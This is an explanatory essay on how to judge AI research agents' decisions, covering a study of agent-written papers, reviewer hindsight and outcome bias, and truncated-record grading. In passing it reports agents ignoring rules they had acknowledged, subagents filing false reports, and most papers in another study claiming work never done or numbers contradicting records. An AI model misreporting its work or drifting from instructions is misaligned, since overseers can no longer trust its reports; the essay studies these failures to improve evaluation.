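| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the general question was useful and the approach fairly new, but he called the experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked its five main traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mostly by counting words from a list for each trait. An agent that trains a model on cheerful text and then counts cheerful words may overstate how well it controls cheerfulness. Africa credited the agent with one surprising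 result, that a model can take on the style associated with broad misbehaviour without misbehaving.

In the alarm project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He believed from his own work that the signals the agent had tried were useless, but he did not accept that their failure ruled out all others. The agent also proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. It beat two existing methods on artificially altered data, but on real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Nguyen considered the detector either a copy of one earlier method or a part of another. He praised the paper for stating its limitations openly.

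Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' starting hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The grades show that the agents chose poor data and drew conclusions their tests couldn't support, but don't suggest that they lacked reasonable ideas at the outset. An expert could see both faults in the write-up, but the team had to read the logs to find out when the agents settled on those tests and how much time and money they had left at that point.

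### What the logs added

In Normal Tech's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the study's leaders say the team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs. They describe five recurring failures, which overlap quite a bit.

The logs matter most for *ineffective backtracking*, because it depends on timing. The personas agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration. After a quick test of one method gave encouraging results, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring at hour five. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It never changed its basic approach again, although it had more than a hundred hours left before the original deadline. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aim within ten hours.

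The team had seen this haste in pilot runs, so they barred the agents from writing before hour 48 unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents could also start a subagent with no memory of the failed approaches and have it begin again, but they rarely did.

*Poor judgment about the bar for publishable research* refers mainly to the data. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated the negative results as substantive findings. Their own reviews were also too lenient, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright.

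Those reviews nevertheless contained many of the experts' criticisms, including that the traits were hand-picked and the word counts were circular. The agents gave *uncreative responses to flaws in the research design*. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the paper no longer overstated its findings, but they didn't design a better experiment. The reviews mixed serious objections with many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

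The accounts include examples of *poor resource awareness*. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports model usage spending of $1,130 and $1,235, about 38% and 41% of the budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

The last failure is *instruction drift*, in which the agents acknowledged rules early in the run and later ignored them, including those on exploration time and paper length. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS can reject a paper without review for exceeding its nine-page limit.

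Africa suspected that the personas results came from choices made after the fact. The team checked the raw model calls and the code and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story, which counts in the agents' favour. The personas agent even gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned the paper's headline claim. Africa may still be partly right, since an agent can choose its measures after seeing the results without concealing anything.

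The reading was open-ended, and the readers did not apply a rubric to each decision. They gave a convincing account of what went wrong, but did not estimate how often the agents decided well. They were trying to explain rejections they already knew about, so early choices may have looked worse to them than they would have at the time.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues ran the alarm question again with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, began to scale up a candidate only when the budget was mostly gone, and had a few hundred dollars left for the paper. The experiments were again too small, and the contribution wasn't new. The one clear improvement was that the agent found and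 used a dataset with a real-world shift, whereas the Opus agent had worked almost entirely with artificial shifts.

The study counts this as reproducing nearly every failure. That seems fair for the weak experiments but less fair for the budget, because the Opus agents left more than half their money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran out too soon. "Poor resource awareness" describes both problems, but they would need nearly opposite remedies. Grading each spending decision would have distinguished them. The authors' scores also cover only the two Opus papers, so the assessment of the repeat depends on the team's own judgment and on AI reviews.

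### Forecasts, and a dispute about the cause

Before the runs, twelve collaborators answered a survey about what they expected. They had full details of the scaffold, and the survey didn't include the research questions.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Median 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better | The authors rejected both papers |
| Median 60% chance of reaching a moderate standard | The reviewers found a few minor results interesting |
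| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | The agents dropped ideas after underpowered tests |
| 9 of 11 expected a loop of errors that the agent couldn't fix | The agents fixed all but one fault, a bug in OpenClaw |
| 7 of 11 expected selective reporting | The team found none |
| 7 of 11 expected obvious formatting mistakes | Both papers broke the page limit |

MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a newsletter issue, concludes that both medians held up. That is generous, because if each paper had an independent 30% chance of acceptance, both would be rejected 49% of the time, so two rejections barely test the forecast. Individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%, and only the 95% estimate looks clearly wrong. The moderate standard is also open to interpretation. The survey defined it as a novel and defensible answer to the question, or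 one that impressed the reviewer. A few interesting side results don't meet the first criterion, and it is debatable whether they meet the second.

The forecasts about the kind of failure are more informative. Seven of the twelve said that if the agents missed the highest standard, it would be because of their creativity and judgment, and only one named execution. But most of those who answered also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering.

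The coauthors still disagree about what to call the failure. Some call it a lack of creativity, while others call it poor reasoning or *epistemic lock-in*, in which the agent becomes so committed to an early belief that it can't use feedback productively. The paper uses the term "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task required rather than a mechanism behind the failure.

Giving a fresh copy of the alarm agent the same data and results at hour fourteen could test these explanations. The copy should often propose something better if the original was locked in, but get stuck too if the original lacked ideas. The team doesn't report trying this. A reviewer who grades decisions doesn't need to settle which explanation is right, because dropping six approaches after small tests, with more than a hundred hours left, was a poor decision either way.

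### How much weight the grades can bear

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Either could have lowered the scores. Africa's notes show a trace of the second problem. He wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but he marked this as something he wouldn't put in a review, and his formal objections don't depend on it. The study's reply is that the papers were unambiguously poor. The AI reviewer's comments offer some support for this, because it saw only the finished PDF and had no competing paper of its own, yet made many of the same criticisms.

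But Kirgis and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether that AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything, because both papers were bad. The human grades have the same limitation, because the human reviewers didn't grade a competent human paper on the same question. We therefore can't tell how high they would have scored a good answer that differed from their own.

The graders weren't independent of the study either. Africa and Nguyen are among its coauthors, and Africa also took part in the survey, so he had forecast the results before he graded one of them. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, co-wrote the original alarm paper and also reviewed the agents' work. This is all disclosed, and a shadow evaluation will always need the original authors, but they could grade without joining the team that designs the study and interprets the logs.

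That team's leaders are also publicly known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway fashion, and evidence that agents can't do open-ended research would support their view. They acknowledge this conflict at length in the paper and write that there is no "unbiased" way to run such an evaluation. As safeguards, they recruited coauthors who disagree with them, reported the disagreements, refined the scaffold in pilot runs and gave the agents generous budgets. They now want "adversarial collaborators", people with opposing expectations, on the core team of future studies.

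They also released the reviews, survey answers, code and logs so that others can check their reading. But they withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the alarm project, because the original alarm paper was still private in August. Outsiders therefore can't check that project, which received the lower score and was the one the team repeated with a second model.

The sample is tiny. The study has five runs (two pilots without extended reasoning, the two main runs and the repeat), and the authors graded only the main runs. An agent whose papers succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The logs partly make up for this because similar mistakes appear in every run, but the same people chose the projects and named the mistakes.

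Critics have mostly objected to the scaffold. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news story from the journal *Nature*, includes a response from Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, an earlier system that automates research from idea to paper. Lu called the study a very good data point but thought that the agents had too few guardrails and that a more constraining scaffold would easily fix some of the problems. A stricter scaffold could plausibly fix the problems with page limits and unspent budgets, but it is harder to see how it would have supplied a better experiment, and the team's own rule about exploration time failed. Still, eight of the twelve forecasters had said that a better scaffold might rescue a failed run, and the Codex repeat doesn't settle whether it would, because it had far less tuning.

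In the same story, Sayash Kapoor, one of the study's leaders, points out that the study left out the choice of research problem. The authors supplied the question, so their grades cover research taste only in the choice of approaches and experiments.

### Similar designs

The team planned more runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and invited researchers with unpublished papers to take part. The August revision of the study includes none of those runs. Other groups have tried designs that avoid some of the study's weaknesses.

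In *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had specialised agent systems produce full papers in the natural sciences. According to Kirgis and colleagues, experts in the field compared each paper with an already published original written by other people. These graders have no work of their own to defend, but they may know the question less well, and the answer may already be available to the agent.

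*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) also uses unpublished questions, and it limits the grader's discretion. Scientists at US national laboratories each proposed a follow-up to their own work and listed the conditions that any acceptable paper must meet. Nine agents wrote fifteen papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Explicit conditions give a scientist less room to mark down a paper for taking an unfamiliar approach, provided the conditions don't assume the scientist's own approach.

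Of those papers, 114 also failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues found no such problems in their final papers, since the main agents had caught all five of their subagents' false reports. Welleck's result is the better guide to how often agents misreport, because it is based on 135 papers rather than two.

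*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training technique that matched the gains from a human-written paper they had never seen. It graded the models on the gains they achieved, without using the opinions of that paper's authors. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A score like this doesn't depend on whether the judge likes the agent's approach, but it works only for questions whose answer is a measurable improvement, which the personas question was not.

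## How knowing the result changes the grade

When Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs, they already knew that the experts had rejected both papers. Knowing the result can bias a reviewer in two ways. *Hindsight bias* means overestimating how foreseeable a result was after learning it. *Outcome bias* means letting a result change the rating of a decision more than is justified by what the result reveals about that decision.

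In the hypothetical medical-questions project, the agent drops worked explanations after a small test, although they would have added 4 points of accuracy. A reviewer who knows this might show hindsight bias by thinking the agent should have expected the idea to work. Another reviewer might accept that the agent had no way of knowing but show outcome bias by still marking it down for losing the 4 points.

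### How foreseeable the result seems

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the founding experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

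Students who had read that the British won the war put the chance of that outcome at 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among students who didn't know how the war ended. This was the largest shift in the experiment. Reading an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome also changed which details seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students rated the importance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 if they believed the British had won, and at 4.28 if they didn't know the outcome.

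Fischhoff then told a new set of students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, not significantly different from 10.8. A third set guessed what other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and overshot by 8.7 points. A reviewer who asks what an agent could reasonably have expected has much the same task as this third group.

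A shift of this size can change a grade. In the medical-questions project, explanations had a 30% chance of adding 4 points, for an expected gain of 1.2 points, less than the 1.5 expected from prompt formats. A reviewer who raises that 30% by 10.8 percentage points, to 40.8%, will value explanations at 0.408 × 4 = 1.63 points and conclude that the agent should have pursued them even without a test.

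The exact size of the shift is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, from 2021, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants, and the average effect was 0.60 standard deviations. The two failures, from 2024 and 2025, both also looked at depressive symptoms, so they may come from a single project. The large replication is a good reason to believe in the effect, but the figure of 10.8 points may not hold for other people and other tasks.

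### The same decision with a different ending

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether a decision's outcome affects how people judge it even when they know the probabilities. They therefore told participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the chance of each outcome.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, they rated the decision an average of 0.70 points higher when it turned out well. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students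 whether they should take the outcome into account. Seven said no, but those seven still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but each of the four had rated the successes higher on average.

In another experiment, the decisions were simple gambles, so nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had extra information. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and at −6.5 if he lost. Participants also rated declining a gamble about 5 points higher if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won. The reviewer of the medical-questions project is in a similar position to these participants after learning that the abandoned idea would have worked.

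The bias can even favour the worse of two decisions. In the last experiment, each participant read about a student who draws cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. The student chooses to draw first from a deck of unknown composition, then switches to an ordinary deck, which is half red. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card makes the unknown deck look worse. But of the 29 participants whose student won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 whose student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

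*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one ending, and the ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64, although that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). The original study found smaller effects, probably in part because its participants rated both endings and many remembered their earlier answers.

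None of these participants was an expert in the decisions they rated. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested 112 practising anaesthesiologists on 21 cases in which a patient was injured. They wrote a second version of each case with identical care but a permanent injury in place of a temporary one, or the reverse. Each reviewer read only one version of a case, according to Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report on a conference where Cheney presented the work. The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

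The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury in the case summary changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed the other way. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 cases. Some of this shift could be reasonable, because a summary always leaves things out and a permanent injury may be slight evidence that the anaesthetist reacted slowly or missed a warning. But both versions described the same care, so a shift of about 30 points seems too large to explain this way.

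Knowing the outcome can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. Cooper describes a related study in which pairs of reviewers agreed only slightly about the care of patients with temporary injuries, but fairly well about the care of patients with permanent ones. They may have agreed more in the permanent cases because reviewers were readier to condemn care that ended badly. Two experts who know that a research project failed might agree for the same reason.

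### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision when the reviewer knows little about what the decision-maker knew. The reviewer can work out how strong that suspicion should be using *Bayes' rule*, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose that half of an agent's decisions are sound. Sound decisions succeed 30% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. For a reviewer who knows only the result, the probability that a decision was sound becomes:

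after a success: (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

after a failure: (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.35 / 0.80 ≈ 0.44

A success adds 25 percentage points to the probability that a decision was sound, while a failure subtracts only about 6. Failure is weak evidence because it follows most decisions of both kinds, 70% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones.

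A failure would be much stronger evidence of poor judgment in routine work, where competent people nearly always succeed. Suppose an agent is repairing its software environment, and sound decisions succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. A failure would then be seven times as likely after an unsound decision as after a sound one.

| Kind of work | Sound decisions that succeed | Unsound decisions that succeed | Probability of soundness after a success | Probability of soundness after a failure |
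|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a new research idea | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Routine repair | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Reviewers who are used to engineering, where a failure usually means someone made a mistake, may judge failed research ideas too harshly.

These figures apply to a reviewer who hasn't read the log. Someone who has read it already knows most of what the result could reveal. In the medical-questions project, for example, a reviewer can tell from the log alone that the test was too small. The soundness of a decision depends only on what the agent knew or could easily have found out, so if a log contained everything the agent knew, the result would deserve no weight. Real logs have gaps, so the result may deserve a little weight. But even with the success rates above, a reviewer who is 90% sure from the log that a decision was sound should still be about 88% sure after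 it fails.

Results deserve more weight when there are many of them. Suppose that an agent's decisions are equally likely to be all sound or all unsound, and that its projects succeed or fail independently of each other. If all ten of its projects fail, the probability that its decisions are sound falls to about 0.07.

The reviewer also has to check what counts as a failure. In Kanke's study of experiments proposed by agents, each agent set a threshold in advance for every experiment. Among the experiments that model graders judged sound, 52% of those proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed the threshold, compared with 25% of those proposed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The two GPT models usually set a stricter test, which required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold and not just the estimate, so the gap doesn't mean that the Claude models had better ideas.

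In one case, four agents tested the same hypothesis. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and met it, and the fourth set it at 8 points and fell short. All three of Kanke's model reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. An expert who marked down the fourth agent for its "failed" experiment would be penalising it for demanding stronger evidence.

If most good ideas fail, the failure of one idea should hardly lower the grade for trying it. A surprising result is more useful as a reason to reread the log, since the reviewer may have missed a clever argument or a bug. But a reviewer who rereads only the failures will find more faults in them. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. Rereading as many successes as failures is a simple precaution.

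### How a log gives away the result

Reviewers can't easily set a result aside once they know it, as Fischhoff's second experiment showed. They could instead grade before learning it, but an agent's log reveals the result in several places.

The most obvious way for reviewers to learn the result is from the write-up. A paper takes far less time to read than a log, so many reviewers will start there and see in the abstract how the project ended. A reviewer who starts with the medical-questions paper, which covers only the work on prompts, may see the work on explanations as a detour that the agent was right to cut short.

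Notes from later in the run can also change how an earlier choice looks. On day four, the agent might write that explanations "never looked promising", although at hour five it had only a near tie on 200 questions. Searching the log for every mention of a decision will bring up such notes. The procedure that Zheng and colleagues use to assemble decisions from scattered messages also shows graders how each choice turned out, because each decision's record includes the result.

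Even a list of files can reveal which idea the agent kept. The agent may have moved its first experiments to a folder called "abandoned" and saved its last ones as "final_prompts_v7". A reviewer who opens the files usually sees their final versions, with later results added to the tables and later comments added to the code. The reviewer can also tell from how much of the log each idea takes up, for example if the agent spent a few hours on explanations and then five days on prompts.

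The agent's own summary of the project can also give clues to the result, even with the final score deleted. An agent writing after the result is in will mostly include details that turned out to matter and leave out the dead ends, which makes the right choice look clearer than it was. Reviewers who work from a record that stops just before the decision avoid most of these clues.

### Research ideas before and after someone carries them out

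*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a large study, shows how much experts' opinions of research ideas can change once results are available. Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from either a human expert or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper.

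Fifty-eight expert reviewers then graded the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. A similar group of experts, including some of the same people, had already scored the same ideas as proposals, in an earlier blind comparison. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows:

| Criterion | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
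|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

From proposal to finished project, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four criteria. The AI ideas scored higher as proposals but slightly lower as finished projects, although the final difference isn't significant when each of the 43 projects counts once. In most cases, proposal scores correlated only weakly with the scores for finished projects.

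Much of this change reflects real information. The effectiveness score was a forecast before the experiments and an assessment of the results afterwards, so it ought to change. One reviewer of a proposal called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said the paper's worth would depend on it. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that one method hardly improved on a basic prompt and that another needed a lot of computation. They also noticed missing comparisons and poor choices of metric, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

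The novelty scores are harder to explain this way. Whether an idea is new doesn't depend on whether it works, but the AI ideas lost a full point on novelty. Reviewers may have recognised older methods more easily when they saw the details, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else, which would be outcome bias. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because the reviewers who saw results also saw a full paper and code.

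Experts may also expect more from a finished paper than from a proposal, since the human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness but lost 0.6 points overall. In six of the AI projects, the researchers also replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which sometimes removed what reviewers had found exciting. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the main result.

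A reviewer of research judgment can judge each newly discovered weakness by whether a careful expert could have seen it in the proposal. A lower grade is fair if the plan left out an obvious comparison, even if nobody noticed until the paper was finished. But if the method simply didn't work, the grade for choosing to test it should stay close to what it was before the result was known.

### Measuring the bias in reviews of agents

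The studies that grade agents' decisions don't show how strong outcome bias is among experts who read agents' logs. Kanke's graders, which are language models, saw each experiment's output before they rated its validity and research value. The model that graded decisions for Zheng and colleagues could also see the results, as could the people who read the logs for Kirgis and colleagues. None of these three studies gave reviewers the same decision with different results, so none measures the bias.

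The method that Caplan and colleagues used on anaesthesiologists would work here if the agent's log were cut off as soon as the result appears. The researchers could change the injury in a medical case summary and leave the rest alone, but everything after a result in an agent's log depends on that result. One group of experts would read the medical-questions log up to the real scores, 60.5% with explanations and 61% without. The other group would read the same log with the scores changed to 70.5% with explanations and 60.5% without, a gain that could happen by luck and would pass the usual significance test. Both groups would then grade the agent's choice to test its idea on only 200 questions.

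That choice is equally weak in both versions, so the average grades should match. If the bias were 0.77 standard deviations, the smaller effect that Aiyer and colleagues found, the study would need just under 30 experts per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 175 experts per group, or fewer if each expert graded decisions from several logs.

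## Grading from the record as it stood before the result

Reviewers find it hard to ignore a result they already know, so the main remedy is to have them grade each decision before they learn how it turned out. Someone cuts the log just before the decision. The reviewer grades the decision from this *truncated record*, then reads on and grades it again. The difference between the two grades shows how much the result changed the reviewer's mind.

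Forensic scientists use a similar procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*. As *Biased and Biasing* describes it, examiners start with the evidence, before they see anything about the suspect or hear a theory of the crime. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* adds that an expanded version orders the remaining information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. Information about a suspect can change how examiners judge the evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recounts an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

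### Cutting the record and grading twice

For an agent's log, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Someone who won't grade the project chooses the decision points and cuts the record just before each one. They also make some cuts at fixed times, because a reviewer who sees cuts only at famous mistakes will expect a mistake at every cut.
2. They restore the project's files as they stood at that moment and remove everything later.
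3. The reviewer reads the truncated record and writes down what a good researcher would do next.
4. The reviewer sees what the agent chose and why, but not the result, then grades the decision and sets its weight. Nobody can change this grade afterwards.
5. The reviewer reads the result and what followed, grades the decision again, and explains any change.
6. For a random share of decisions, the reviewer gives the second grade without receiving anything new.

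For step 2, the person preparing the record has to delete the later messages from the log. The write-up, later notes, file contents, folder names and version history can also reveal the result, so the preparer has to remove each of these or restore it to its earlier state.

Filtering files by date can fail too. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) uses a database copied in 2026 to reconstruct what an observer could have known on a past date. Some records dated before the cut-off had entered the database after it, and others had changed since. For future forecasts, the plan is to keep a dated copy of the database. A team running an agent could likewise save the whole project folder every hour. A program can then check the truncated record for anything that didn't exist at the cut-off. *GroundEval* (2026) similarly checks whether an agent answering a question about a past date used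 only documents available to the person concerned at that time.

The grading form should have separate fields for the decision and for what later happened to it. Gong and colleagues separate the two in their annotations of human projects, where a genuine research decision still counts as one even if the researchers later removed or replaced what they had chosen.

### What the gap between the grades measures

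Part of the gap comes from simply looking twice. In an experiment described below, five language models reconsidered their choices between two research plans without any new information, and they changed about 29% of their answers. People are probably steadier, but step 6 is there to find out. The effect of the result is then:

effect of the result = (average change after seeing the result) − (average change after rereading alone)

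Suppose grades fall by 0.5 points on average after a bad result, rise by 0.2 after a good one, and fall by 0.1 after rereading alone. After subtracting the change from rereading, the bad results lowered the grades by 0.4 points and the good ones raised them by 0.3.

Some of that effect may be legitimate, because later events can expose something the reviewer missed. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models score an agent's actions in simulated household tasks, first from the record up to each action and then from the whole record. On a set of actions from successful attempts, one model's average score rose from 0.41 to 0.59, and the other five models' scores also rose. In one task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. From the partial record, the model gave 0.79 to putting the cold mug in the cabinet and 0.20 to opening the microwave.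 From the whole record, it gave them 0.60 and 0.76, which is closer to the truth.

Liu and colleagues asked whether each action had helped, but an action can help by luck. In both passes, a reviewer of research judgment should instead ask whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew. The explanation in step 5 helps separate good reasons for changing a grade, such as "I missed a bug that was visible in the code at hour three", from bad ones, such as "it didn't work".

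The second grade can still be biased even when the reviewer has studied the evidence first. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged how people with a single gunshot wound had died. For one case, a group saw the autopsy findings alone, and 22 chose homicide and 2 suicide. After they read background information that pointed to suicide, 28 chose suicide and 3 homicide. Another group read the same background before the autopsy findings, and after seeing both, 13 chose suicide and 11 homicide. The order shouldn't have mattered, though the background may have been good evidence. The first grade should therefore be the measure of the agent's judgment, with the gap between the two grades reported separately.

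Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, came close to measuring this gap for agents. They cut agents' records at 502 points where two directions were open, and used the later outcomes to label one direction as better. Two reviewers examined 100 of these questions. They first chose a direction, then saw summaries of what had happened and judged again. The paper reports only the second judgments. Of these, 28 showed no clear preference, and 170 of the other 172 matched the labels. This high agreement isn't surprising, since both the labels and the reviewers relied on the outcomes. The first judgments would have shown how often people could choose correctly without knowing the outcomes.

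### Senior researchers' corrections as a test

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used truncated records to test whether models and people can recognise a good correction to a research plan. For about six months, senior researchers supervised agents on 26 projects in six fields, with projects ranging from cloth simulation to cell tracking. They checked several times a day and stepped in when an agent was going wrong. Sun and colleagues turned these interventions into 248 cases.

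Each case contains two plans, the agent's original and a corrected one, along with the project's files from just before the intervention. The evaluator picks the plan that seems better, and the corrected plan always counts as the right answer, so guessing would score 50%. In 123 cases the agent had planned badly, for example by starting a costly run before basic checks or by running a test too small to answer the question. In 122 it was about to answer a different question from the project's own, and in 88 it had overlooked a suspicious result. Many cases belong to more than one group.

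In one project, a small language model had scored 0 out of 480 on a set of programming problems. According to a project note, earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the scoring, so the agent planned to try a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small model and asked for more suitable tasks. A later audit found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text, and 70 answers were correct when regraded.

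Sun and colleagues tested five models with the project record and with the two plans alone. These are the scores at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before answering:

| Evaluator | With the project record | With the plans alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
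| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Average of the five models | 39.2% | 55.8% |
| Researchers new to the projects | 73.4% | not tested |

The best score by any model with the record, at any setting, was 63.5%, from GPT-6 Astra at a higher effort.

All five models did worse with the record, although for Astra the drop could be due to chance. The record contains the agent's own explanations, and the models often accepted them. In the cloth project, the agent had fixed four of six physical parameters at zero in every run. Claude Opus 5 defended this as a "standing, human-authorized restriction", but the agent had imposed it on itself. Long records are also harder to use, so misplaced trust may not explain the whole drop. Human reviewers should watch for the same mistake, because truncating a record hides the result but leaves in the agent's explanations.

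The human score comes from thirteen PhD students and postdocs who had never worked on the projects. They read the record through an interface that showed the two plans in random order. An AI assistant could explain the record and the differences between the plans, but the reader made the final choice. The readers chose correctly in 182 of the 248 cases. Sun and colleagues don't report how long the readers took or whether any case had more than one reader. The score counts one answer per case, so we can't tell how often readers would have agreed.

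### What a 26.6% miss rate means

The readers missed 66 cases, or 26.6%. Some of these misses may come from the answer key, so 26.6% may not be the error rate for people judging research plans.

Sun and colleagues could see the completed project history when they chose and wrote the cases. In the programming case, the senior researcher asked only for suitable tasks, but the test represents that correction with a more precise plan, which also includes fixing the extraction of answers. The case isn't unfair, because a careful reader could have found the fault in the code at the time, but someone given the plan already knows where to look.

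The agent's plan is also wrong in every case, because a case exists only where someone corrected the agent. A reader who can tell which plan continues the agent's work could score 100% by always rejecting that plan. Sun and colleagues told the readers about the study but don't say whether the readers knew that the agent's plan was always wrong. A fairer test would include decisions that the senior researchers had reviewed and left unchanged, and corrections that made things worse.

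The selection of cases makes the comparison between people and models hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues collected 120 model answers to each candidate case and, with four exceptions, kept a case only if a minimum share of the answers favoured each plan. This removed decisions that the models nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. As they acknowledge, the scores don't measure accuracy on research decisions in general. They selected cases using answers from the same five models they then tested, not human ones, so the readers' lead of about 10 points could be larger or smaller on ordinary decisions.

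Grok 4.6 wrote all the cases, so the wording may have suited some models better than others. In a pilot with three writers, Grok gained no advantage on its own cases, but the choice of writer seemed to matter. On the same 13 decisions, Astra's score with the plans alone ranged from 53.8% to 76.9% depending on the writer. Each score is based on only 26 answers, so part of the range is probably due to chance.

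The readers' assistant may have helped them by saving hours of searching, or hurt them by persuading some to accept the agent's plan. By default it ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored lowest of the five models when using the record. There was no group of unaided readers, so the 73.4% measures the combined performance of people and assistants.

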